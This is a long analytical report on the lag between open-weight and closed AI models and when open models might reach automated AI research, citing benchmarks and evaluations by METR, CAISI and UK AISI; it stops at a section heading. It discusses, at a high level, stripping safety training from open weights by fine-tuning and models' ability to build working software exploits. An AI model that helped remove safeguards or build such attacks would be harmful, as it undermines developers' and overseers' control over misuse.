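# Open-weight models reaching automated AI research soon after closed labs

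## What it means for open-weight models to follow closed labs into automated research

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model whose developer publishes its trained parameters, so anyone with suitable hardware can download, run and modify it. A closed model stays on its developer's machines, and other people can use it only through the developer's service, if at all. At the end of 2026, the strongest models are closed and come from a few companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Open-weight models have so far reached each new level of ability some months after closed ones.

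Closed labs use their models to do a growing share of AI research. If models come to do nearly all of it, and open-weight models stay only months behind, then anyone could soon download, for free, a system able to do the job of an AI lab's research staff. The system would spread from a few known labs to many people, and nobody would have a list of who had it.

### Weights, code and access

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a fairly short program that applies them to input text. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) describes weights as the parameters that determine how a model prioritises different parts of its input, and so how it behaves. The developer sets their values through training, in which the model predicts text or attempts tasks and an algorithm adjusts the weights after each attempt so that the next one goes slightly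 better. Training a leading model can take months in a large data centre. Using the finished model is called inference, and a single answer costs very little. Anyone who downloads the weights therefore gets the result of the expensive training without paying for it.

Open source requires more than published weights. In *Open Language Models*, a guest lecture at Harvard, Lambert (2026) reserves the term "open source" for releases that also include the training data and code, such as the OLMo models he helped build. Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen, Moonshot's Kimi, and the models of DeepSeek and Zhipu are only open-weight. For *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none supplied the account of training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires.

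The holder of an open-weight model can run it and alter it, but cannot rebuild it from scratch without the training recipe. Scott Alexander takes some comfort from this in a note at the end of Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*. He recalls that when OpenAI planned in 2016 to publish its work, critics pictured AI as an algorithm that could leak and let anyone with a copy become their own frontier lab. As it turned out, people can use a downloaded model but not improve upon it. Automated research could weaken this distinction, because a model that can do the work of a lab's research staff might help its holder reconstruct the recipe. The main thing still separating the holder from a lab would then be computing power.

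### What automated AI research would consist of

Automated AI research means AI systems doing the work of AI researchers and engineers, from choosing experiments to running and interpreting them. In July 2025, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held a workshop on the subject with lab researchers, policy experts and forecasters. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers et al., 2026), an account of the workshop, separates the tasks of research engineers from those of research scientists. Engineers write the code for an experiment, watch for crashes, fix bugs, find efficiency gains and build datasets. Scientists come up with hypotheses, design experiments, interpret unexpected results and decide which ideas should get the lab's limited computing power.

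Toner and colleagues also arrange the work as a ladder of roughly increasing difficulty for AI:

1. Software and hardware engineering, including debugging and the management of computing clusters.
2. Conducting experiments, including data gathering and analysis.
3. Ideation, which covers proposing experiments and drawing lessons from them.
4. Strategy and leadership, meaning the choice of direction and the running of whole research campaigns.

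Fully automating research requires models that can tell which experiments are worth running. If only people can do that, a lab still depends on them even when its models write all its code and run all its experiments.

In this report, the threshold is the point at which AI systems can do nearly all of the work of an AI lab's research staff. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses a slightly stricter standard, requiring AI that could replace any remote research worker at frontier AI companies. OpenAI has a similar goal of building a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028.

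No one is likely to cross this line on a single day, partly because "nearly all" is imprecise. Toner and colleagues cite Amdahl's law, a principle from computer science that the parts of a process nobody has sped up limit the speed of the whole. If AI does a fraction *p* of the work instantly and people do the rest, in sequence, at their old speed, the whole runs at most 1/(1 − *p*) times as fast. The maximum speedup is tenfold at 90 per cent automation and a hundredfold at 99 per cent, yet both levels could count as "nearly all". Some of the workshop's participants also expected the total work to grow as AI takes over parts of it, because human researchers would keep finding new kinds of contribution that further progress needs and that AI cannot yet make.

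Automation is also hard to measure. Toner and colleagues knew of no benchmarks for the top two rungs in January 2026, and they warn that evidence of progress there may arrive only shortly before full automation does. Outsiders can estimate how much faster research is going, but a lab could double its pace while people still chose every direction. Even the estimates of speed are uncertain. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, spent eleven weeks in 2026 examining research at Anthropic and concluded that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks.

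Anthropic told the public in August that the speed-up was real but had not reached a factor of two. METR, working from the private version of the same document, derived a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators (Brinsa, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, 2026). METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). Readers cannot easily check who was right, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026). If the company and an evaluator with inside access can disagree about an early marker, agreement that the threshold itself has been crossed will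 probably come gradually, over months.

### The order of events

The case runs as follows. A closed lab trains a model that crosses the threshold and puts it to work internally. There is nothing exotic about this step: Toner and colleagues report that frontier companies already use new models for their own research before releasing them. The time for which a lab keeps a model to itself is the holding time. The lab then releases the model, or one of equal ability, to paying customers. Meanwhile other developers are working towards the same level, and eventually one of them reaches it and publishes the weights. The time between the closed release and the matching open one is the public lag. Hence:

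time from first crossing to open weights = holding time + public lag

If the holding time is three months and the public lag is four, the average that the research institute Epoch AI has measured since January 2026, the weights would appear seven months after the crossing. Published comparisons measure only the public lag. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) notes that labs may have reached the scores in his figures earlier with private models. The holding time could also grow, since a company that gains an edge from automated research has a reason to keep its best model private.

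An open-weight model follows a closed lab into automated research when it reaches the capability level the first lab had when it crossed that threshold. The first lab will have moved on by then, perhaps a long way if AI that improves AI makes research accelerate. Several closed developers may also cross within months of one another, in which case a handful of labs would already have AI capable of automated research when the open weights arrive.

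The last step also requires a decision, because whoever trained the model must choose to release its weights, knowing what it can do.

### What publication changes

A company that offers a model as a service keeps a good deal of control over it. It can see what customers ask for, refuse requests, close accounts, fix a fault for everyone at once, or withdraw the model. If the model could do research, the company could also see which experiments it was running and stop them, and a government that wanted them stopped would know which company to contact.

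A developer loses control of a model once it publishes the weights. Anyone can copy the files and pass them on, and the developer cannot recall them or learn who is running the model and for what purpose. If someone discovers a dangerous flaw a month later, the developer can release a corrected version, but the old copies keep working and their owners do not have to switch.

Anyone who holds the weights can also change the model. Developers train their models to decline harmful requests, but that training is stored in the same weights the holder can edit. Özcan and colleagues explain that a holder can change a model's behavior by training it on new data, known as fine-tuning, with minimal cost and effort. They also cite research in which well-meaning users accidentally weakened a model's safety training by making small changes for other reasons, and standard tests often failed to detect the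 damage. Safeguards against some kinds of AI research would be no harder to remove than safeguards against helping with hacking.

In July 2026, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and other companies published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter urging American policymakers not to restrict open models prematurely. The signatories accept that developers can't control weights once they are published and that "modified versions are difficult to trace or reverse", but they dispute what should follow from that.

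Licences are a partial substitute for control. Some allow nearly any use, while others carry conditions. Lambert gives the example of Zhipu's GLM-5.3, whose licence requires a security review from companies above a $10 billion threshold, but he adds that courts have yet to test many of these terms. Özcan and colleagues mention allegations that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes although the licence forbade it. Licences work best against firms with legal departments and assets to lose, but those firms need the least oversight.

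### Five labs and thousands of holders

If only five closed labs have research-capable models, someone who wants to know how the labs use them has five organisations to visit, and an agreement among the labs needs five signatures. Once the weights of such a model are public, thousands of parties in many jurisdictions could have it, and an agreement among the careful ones would not bind the rest. The channels for distributing open models already exist. Hugging Face, the main site where developers publish them, carried more than 200,000 text-generation models when Özcan and colleagues wrote in mid-2025.

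But automated research takes computing power as well as a copy of the weights. Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model in December 2026, has about 1.1 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, it fits on a hard drive that a student can afford, but the student's laptop could not run it at a useful speed. Automated research needs inference compute to run the AI researchers and experiment compute to test their ideas by training and evaluating other models. Forethought expects that, soon after the threshold, the available hardware could run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human ones. Someone with a single rented server might run a few, and would then have little compute left for experiments.

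"Thousands of holders" is therefore an upper bound on the number of new competitors, and the actual number is probably far lower. The figure is a better estimate of how many parties could do work that needs only modest computing power, such as removing a model's safeguards or using small models to search for a cheaper training method. Much of the disagreement is about how much damage or benefit could come from such work.

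One view is that a lag of months makes open models irrelevant, because the closed labs' newer systems would by then far outclass them. Andrew Dickson (2025), in *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models...*, objects to forecasts that leave open models out. Others fear that the spread of capable models makes restraint impossible. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) make the weaker claim, in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, that controlling what gets built and where it goes becomes less feasible as developers multiply. Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, regards the lag as an "adaptation buffer", time for society to prepare for an ability before it becomes widely accessible, though she is writing about misuse by bad actors, not automated research. The signatories of the July letter see the spread itself as a protection, because relying on a few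 closed models creates a few single points of failure and leaves a critical technology in very few hands.

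## How far open-weight models trail closed ones

Estimates of the public lag run from about two months to about ten. Some of that spread reflects real differences between models and between skills, and the rest comes from how people measure the lag.

### How to compute a lag

The simplest method needs one scale on which every model has a score. Raschka used the Progress Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. The calculation has three steps:

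1. Note an open model's score and the day its weights became public.
2. Find the first publicly available closed model that scored as high or higher.
3. Count the days between the two releases.

The Chinese developer Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026. The model scores 337, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier, on 1 September. Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the best open model on 3 December, so the lag had grown to 93 days by then. Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open model, scores 323. Its weights came out on 1 December, 175 days after Claude Fable 5 reached that level, which puts American open developers about six months behind the closed frontier and three months behind Moonshot. Some earlier open models had lags at release between those of Kimi K3.1 Pro and Ergo, with Llama 3.1 405B at 71 days, Kimi K3 at 95 and DeepSeek-R1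 at 130.

Both figures for Kimi K3.1 Pro are correct. The public lag is 64 days, and 93 days is the age of the best ability that anyone can download. That age grows by one day every day until a stronger open model appears, so its average over many days is higher than the lag on release days. If open developers released a leading model every four months, always 64 days behind, the average age would be about four months.

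One open release can also catch up with several closed models at once. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Fable 5.1 and surpassed Fable 5, which had come out on 9 June. Unless another open model reached Fable 5's level first, the wait for an open equivalent was 148 days, which Raschka's 64-day figure does not include.

These lags can be measured only after an open model catches up, so if the gap has started to widen, that will not appear in the figures until months later. For example, Claude Fable 5.2 led the index on 3 December with a score of 368, and the lag for that score can't be computed until an open model reaches it.

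### Averages over many benchmarks

Epoch AI measures the lag with its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch took the best open model and found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The lag averaged four months. Epoch had previously found an average of three months for January 2023 to October 2025.

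To judge whether a difference is significant, Epoch recalculates the index many times from random resamples of the benchmark results. It treats an open model as having caught up if it comes out ahead in at least 5 per cent of the recalculations. That rule is generous to open models, and the average lag grows from four months to six if the open model's central estimate has to be higher.

The choice of comparison model can matter as much. In Epoch's May 2026 scores, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released that April, scores 151.6. OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150.0, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, scores 153.5. Kimi K2.6 is eight months behind if the lag is measured from GPT-5, which it narrowly beats, but five months behind if it is measured from Gemini 3 Pro, which scores higher. Raschka's rule uses the second method.

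Scores also change when an index's maintainers add results and recalculate it. Moonshot's Kimi K2 was 15 points below GPT-5 in Epoch's October 2025 figures but 9 points below in the May 2026 figures, although neither model had changed. The gap between the open and closed frontiers in 2026 averaged only 8 points, so a 6-point shift can easily alter a lag by months. Raschka chose the Progress Index to avoid this problem, since Artificial Analysis changes the tests in its better-known Intelligence Index from version to version.

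### Public and private benchmarks

DeepSeek released V4 Pro in April 2026. On the benchmarks in DeepSeek's own report, the model was about level with closed models that were two months old. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested it that month and found it about level with GPT-5, which was eight months old.

CAISI treats models like students and benchmark tasks like exam questions. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

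pᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

CAISI then estimates the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit the results, giving equal weight to hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. V4 Pro scored 800 points, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. Every additional 200 points triples the odds of solving a task, so GPT-5.5's odds were more than ten times V4 Pro's.

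CAISI committed to its benchmarks before it saw the results, and some of them were private. Most of the gap came from the private benchmarks and from a hard hacking test that DeepSeek had not reported. V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on three public sets of competition mathematics. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public collection of real software bugs, it scored 74 per cent to Opus's 79. But on PortBench, a private test of rewriting programs in another programming language, it scored 44 per cent to Opus's 60.

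A 2026 tally of 17 benchmarks found open models roughly eight to ten months behind closed ones on the eight private benchmarks and four to six months behind on the nine public ones. It set score thresholds on each benchmark, usually five percentage points apart, and measured the time between a closed model first crossing each threshold and an open model doing so, which gave about 110 measurements. The most likely explanation for the smaller gap on public benchmarks is tuning. A developer can train a model on tasks that closely resemble a public benchmark, or fail to remove the benchmark's questions from the training data, and the score then rises by more than the underlying ability. Closed labs can do this too, but open developers seem to do it more.

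Private benchmarks have their own problems, some of which exaggerate the gap. Testers often run open models through outside hosting companies to keep their questions secret, and a badly configured host can lower a model's score without anyone noticing. OpenAI has also had access to material from FrontierMath, a private mathematics benchmark. Poor hosting probably does not explain the eight-month gap CAISI found, because CAISI ran V4 Pro on cloud servers it set up itself and checked that it could reproduce one of DeepSeek's published scores.

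The pattern appeared again two months later. Zhipu, the Chinese developer also known as Z.ai, said that its new GLM-5.2 fell between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 in coding ability. Opus 4.7 was then two months old. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) placed the model's overall ability level with that of GPT-5.2, which was six months old. On PortBench, GLM-5.2 scored 42 per cent, no better than V4 Pro, while GPT-5.5 scored 78 per cent.

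Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, combined several tests of coding, web research and office work and found that Kimi K3 may score higher than Claude Fable 5. They still prefer Fable for their own daily work, partly because Anthropic's surrounding software is better and partly because they consider benchmarks an imperfect stand-in for real tasks. Clark, in *Import AI 465*, suspects that Moonshot tuned Kimi K3 to benchmarks in a way that somewhat weakened its general ability. Clark co-founded Anthropic, a competitor of Moonshot, so he is not a neutral judge, but the results on private tests are consistent with his suspicion.

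### Short and long hacking tasks

Governments have tested hacking more thoroughly than most other skills. According to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the best open models trail closed ones by four to seven months. UK AISI tests models on narrow tasks, which each call for a specific skill such as finding a flaw in a web application, and on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model has to plan and carry out a whole attack. The lags are longer on the ranges. One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

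UK AISI and CAISI both tested V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, so it is possible to see how far the lag of a single model depends on the test:

| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's own comparison | about 2 months | 2 months or less (coding) |
| Narrow hacking tasks, UK AISI | 5 months | 4 months |
| The Last Ones, UK AISI | more than 7 months | just under 7 months |
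| Overall ability, CAISI | 8 months | 6 months |

Two models can perform almost equally on short tasks and very differently on long ones, because small differences in reliability compound with each step. On a 30-step task with no chance to correct mistakes, a model that gets each step right 95 per cent of the time finishes about one attempt in five, while a model that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time finishes about three in four. UK AISI treats its own comparison with some caution because it has fewer cyber ranges than narrow tasks and cannot tell whether a model that stalls lacks hacking skill or the ability to keep a long plan going.

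The starkest result came in July 2026, when the two institutes tested Kimi K3 together just before Moonshot published its weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers ExploitBench, a set of 41 real flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine. A model has to turn each known flaw into a working attack, with partial credit for each stage. The last stage is arbitrary code execution, where the attacker can run any program on the target machine. Kimi K3 reached this stage on none of the 41 tasks, while the leading US models reached it on an average of 20.

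Kimi K3 was only 95 days behind on a general index, but it failed completely at something the leading US models could do about half the time. The difference looks smaller with partial credit, where Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent and the leading US models averaged 76.2 per cent, The Decoder reports. On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and the leading US models reached step 28.5, though Kimi K3 completed the entire attack in one of its ten attempts. The institutes called their assessment preliminary and tested the US models with some safeguards switched off.

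But by late September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic had found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026) that Zhipu's next model could build complete attacks on its own. Anthropic had announced the first model with that ability, Claude Mythos Preview, five months earlier.

How far GLM-5.3 trails again depends on the test. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* gives Zhipu's own figures. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 per cent on CyberGym, which tests whether models can find flaws, compared with 83.8 for Anthropic's Mythos 5. On ExploitBench, it scored 54.4, compared with 78.0 for Mythos 5. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* instead uses Epoch's cyber index, which draws on about fifteen benchmarks. Epoch AI notes that most of them measure building attacks, where GLM-5.3 is weaker.

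### How hard the testers try

A model can do better on a test with a better prompt or a larger budget. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on mathematics using a special prompt that Zhipu supplied, and the scores were 5 to 10 per cent lower without it. UK AISI made no special effort to get the most out of the open models it tested and believes it slightly underestimated them.

The token budget, or how much text a model can process during a test, can matter even more. The Decoder describes a Lyptus Research study that measured the length of hacking tasks AI models can manage, based on how long a human would need. OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex managed tasks of about 3.1 hours with two million tokens and 10.5 hours with ten million. Lyptus found that the task length models can manage has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, so the gain from the larger budget was equivalent to about ten months of progress. Lyptus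 also found that open models were 5.7 months behind closed ones. If one model gains more than another from extra tokens, the choice of budget could change the measured lag by months.

### Whether the gap is closing

The evidence conflicts on whether the gap is shrinking. UK AISI measured a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open models from the first nine months of 2025. Cloutier and colleagues divide the history of language models into three eras and find that open models have caught up with the first leading closed model of each era about twice as fast as in the era before. In the latest era, Kimi K2.6 took 4.8 months to pass Claude Opus 4.5, and GLM-5.2 took six months to pass GPT-5.2. But Epoch's average gap rose from three months to four, and in the tally of 17 benchmarks, the gap was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and has grown since.

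The findings conflict partly because the studies measure different things. Cloutier and colleagues measure how long open developers take to pass a fixed target. In the latest era, OpenAI and Anthropic have together released a model every 51 days on average, compared with every 120 days in the previous era, so the frontier may have moved well beyond the target by the time an open model passes it. Epoch's increase of one month is smaller than the difference between its estimates under generous and strict rules. The narrowing in hacking is probably real, since one institute measured it with broadly the same methods. For general ability, the evidence doesn't support a confident claim that the gap is widening or narrowing.

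### The best figure for research work

AI researchers may spend weeks on a question with no answer key, and the useful questions are ones that nobody has put into a benchmark. Tests with private questions and long tasks are therefore the better guides, and they show lags of about six to ten months. The best single figure is CAISI's eight months for V4 Pro, because CAISI chose its tests in advance, kept some of them private, ran the model itself and covered several fields. The 17-benchmark tally found a similar lag on private tests, of eight to ten months. Lags are also similar on unusual tasks that few developers are likely to have trained for. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months in reasoning about IKEA furniture assembly.

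The eight-month figure may already be too high, because it describes a model from April 2026 and GLM-5.2 was only six months behind on CAISI's next assessment. The tally suggests that lags on private tests are nearly twice those on public ones. If that ratio holds for Kimi K3.1 Pro, its 64-day lag would be about four months on private tests. But even PortBench is a well-defined task with a program to copy, and the lag could be greater on longer, vaguer work.

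All these measurements start at public release, so they leave out the holding time between the end of training and release. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it. Cloutier and colleagues assume that Anthropic finished training Mythos in mid-February 2026, which would be 114 days before it released Fable 5 to the public. On that assumption, Ergo's weights came out 289 days after Anthropic first had a model of that level, but the published lag includes only 175 of those days.

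## How much AI research closed and open models can already do

Closed models now speed up research considerably at the labs that train them, but people still direct the work. Open models nearly match closed ones on well-defined engineering tasks, but there is much less evidence on whether they can choose good experiments.

### The pace of research at Anthropic

The best public evidence about a closed lab is METR's assessment of Anthropic, which measured the company's progress on well-specified tasks using its internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

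The estimate relies on internal models that the public has never used. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump at Claude Mythos and otherwise no change in pace. That reading is hard to defend once the internal models are included. But the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

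METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Tadepalli (2026) objects in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that a lab whose researchers suddenly work faster has a strong incentive to give them more experiment compute. After allowing for that, he puts AI's share below half. Outsiders can't settle the disagreement because Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for the 80 per cent figure.

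### How much faster the researchers work

Doubling the pace of progress takes far more than twice the research labour. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates the increase in three steps:

1. Models improve through better methods and through more training compute. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, methods must improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double. Cotra widens this to 2 to 3 times, because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are both uncertain.
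2. Finding better methods takes labour *L* and experiment compute *C*. If both matter equally, the pace of discovery is proportional to √(*L* × *C*). With *C* unchanged, making discovery two to three times as fast takes four to nine times the labour.
3. Researchers use up the easiest ideas first, so keeping up the faster pace takes more and more labour. After several months of it, Cotra's rough figure is ten times.

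Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about twelve times, which is surprisingly close to the calculated figure. But the result depends heavily on the second step of the calculation. Tadepalli uses a similar formula, from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which the pace of discovery is proportional to *L*^0.55 × *C*^0.45, where *L* is labour and *C* is experiment compute. Under that formula, tripling the pace takes about 7.4 times the labour if experiment compute stays fixed, but only three times the labour if experiment compute also triples.

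The amount of code researchers write is an even less reliable guide, because eight times as much code does not amount to eight times as much research. Kwa, also at METR, discusses this in a post on Anthropic's figures. One reader's reply describes a product team that could test more ideas once code became easier to produce, but found good ones about as often as before.

A tenfold gain in labour also doesn't mean that AI does nine-tenths of the research unaided. According to Bot Mutiny, METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human involvement. But Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" suggesting that such contributions could come soon.

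In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's evaluations. It still occasionally misread nuanced instructions. On a more open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise. METR concluded that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

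### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI", and Cotra sets out its two conditions. First, the company must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. Second, automated research must be a plausible cause, rather than faster growth in compute or other inputs.

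In early November 2026, Anthropic told prospective investors in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra thought METR's findings showed that it already had. In an amended filing on 10 November, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold. It said it based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current models.

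The policy allows this, since expecting a doubling is enough. But the company's statement is therefore partly a forecast and does not confirm METR's estimate of what has already happened. A doubling is also far short of near-complete automation. Mowshowitz quotes the writer Benjamin Todd's extrapolation of Anthropic's internal data, in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and research is plausibly close to full automation by the end of that year. Lorica notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Both are reasons to take Todd's dates seriously, but a trend of about a year is a weak basis for predicting the last and hardest part of the work.

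### Choosing experiments

Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) designed *TasteVal* to measure research judgement separately from engineering. In each of its eight open-ended AI research tasks, the model designs experiments and draws conclusions, while a fixed coding agent runs the experiments, so a model gains little from being a better programmer. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts and compared each model with the best human attempt on each task.

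Claude Opus 5.5 used experiment compute 2.3 times as efficiently as experts' best attempts. If an expert needed 100 hours of chip time to reach a result, the model would need about 43. That efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

Models do worse when they have to judge an idea without testing it. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) gave models 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and asked which proposal in each pair was better. Experienced researchers would agree with the benchmark's answers an estimated 77 per cent of the time. Claude Fable 5 did best of the models tested, scoring 60 per cent at its highest reasoning effort and 48 per cent at its lowest. Guessing would score 50 per cent. With so few pairs, the margin of error is about ten points either way, so even the 60 per cent score is barely distinguishable from guessing.

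METR found a similar weakness in November 2026, when it published new tests of public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). One task was to design an evaluation of AI models that METR's researchers might want to use. METR's staff did not consider any of the designs useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

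These results are compatible with TasteVal's. A model working on a TasteVal task can run an experiment, see the result and change course. TASTE and the evaluation-design task don't offer this feedback, and people's opinions decide the score. A model could disagree with the researchers behind TASTE and be right. The models also differ in age. Fable 5 came out in June and Opus 5.5 in September, and three months is long enough for a doubling on TasteVal's measure.

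The best closed models are probably already very good at finding the next experiment once someone has chosen a question and a way to measure success, but much less reliable at choosing the question. On Toner and colleagues' ladder, models have made real progress on the third rung, ideation, but the fourth, strategy, still depends on people.

### Open models as engineers

Open models look strongest on short engineering tasks. On version 2.1 of Terminal-Bench, which tests whether a model can complete tasks by typing commands into a computer, Kimi K3 scored 88.3 per cent and GLM-5.3 scored 88.2, compared with 88.8 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. These scores were reproduced by MindStudio, a software company, and appear to come from Zhipu's own comparison, since the hacking scores beside them match those Zhipu published.

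A test cannot separate models well when most of them score close to 90 per cent. On the harder version 3.0, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 34.6, Fable 5 scored 33.7, GLM-5.3 scored 28.3 and Kimi K3 scored 17.4. Kimi K3's score was about half that of GPT-5.6 Sol, although the two were level on the earlier version. The two versions have different tasks, so only scores within a version are comparable.

Moonshot has also shown Kimi K3 working on chip design and on a compiler, which translates code into instructions for a chip. Better chips and compilers help AI labs by making training cheaper. These demonstrations show what the model managed at least once, on projects Moonshot chose, but not how often it fails.

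Open models' lower prices partly make up for their lower reliability. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that GLM-5.3 scored 60 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index at $0.68 per task, while Claude Opus 5 scored 63 at $2.34. At those prices, three runs of GLM-5.3 cost less than one run of Opus 5. The extra runs are valuable if an automatic test can identify the successful attempt, but they help much less when a researcher has to decide which of three research plans is best.

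### Training a model in ten hours

PostTrainBench is closer to actual AI research than Terminal-Bench is. An AI agent receives a base model, a target benchmark, ten hours and one Nvidia H100, a chip common in AI data centres. The base model has learned to predict text but has not been trained to follow instructions or answer questions. Labs add those abilities in a later stage called post-training, which the agent has to do by itself.

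LLM Stats' *PostTrainBench* describes a full cycle in which the agent creates training data, trains the model, evaluates the result and tries again. The agent has to decide what data to use, how to train and when to stop. The targets include AIME 2025 and GSM8K (mathematics), GPQA (science), HumanEval (programming) and BFCL (use of software tools). An agent that submits no model gets the base model's score. According to the benchmark's own site, some agents give up well before the ten hours are over.

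In March 2026, the best agent averaged 23.2 per cent. The official instruction-tuned models, which the base models' developers post-trained themselves, averaged 51.1 per cent. The comparison puts the agents at a disadvantage because they had only ten hours and one chip, far less than a developer's team has. But it also favours them in one respect, since an agent can train for a single benchmark while a developer has to produce a model that is good at many things. The 28-point gap therefore doesn't directly measure how far AI agents are from replacing a post-training team.

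The benchmark gives open and closed models the same research task. On 19 February 2026, its maintainers added three open models, GLM-5, Kimi K2.5 and MiniMax M2.5, and two closed ones, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex. Opus 4.6 immediately took first place. It ran in Claude Code, Anthropic's software for coding agents, while the open models ran in a general-purpose alternative called OpenCode, so part of its advantage may have come from the software. The fairest comparison for the open models is with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which the maintainers added a day later and also ran in OpenCode.

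Later results show how much the surrounding software can matter. Wizwand's *General Reasoning Average on PostTrainBench* collected these scores in May 2026:

| Agent | Weights | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Official instruction-tuned models | | 44.8 |
| GLM-4.7 with ANDES | Open | 31.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (1M) | Closed | 28.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (xHigh) | Closed | 25.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Closed | 23.2 |
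| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Closed | 22.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | Closed | 21.3 |
| GPT-5.4 (High) | Closed | 20.7 |
| GLM-4.7, scaffold only | Open | 20 to 21 |

With only a scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its work, the open model GLM-4.7 scored about the same as GPT-5.4. The full ANDES method raised its score by about 11 points, above every closed agent on the list. The developers of ANDES reported both GLM-4.7 scores themselves, and a closed model might gain as much from the same method. Still, the result suggests that someone with an open model can narrow the gap considerably without waiting for a better model. The two entries for Opus 4.6 differ by five points, which is more than the gap between most neighbouring models.

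These scores can't be compared directly with the March headline figures. The official models average 44.8 in Wizwand's list but 51.1 in the March results, probably because the two averages cover different tasks or weight them differently. LLM Stats lists a score of 37.1 per cent for MiniMax M3, which would be the highest of any agent mentioned here. But LLM Stats tracks no other model on the benchmark, so it has no closed-model score to compare with M3's. For now, the February leaderboard is the safest evidence on how open and closed models compare, though it is ten months old.

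### Longer and vaguer research

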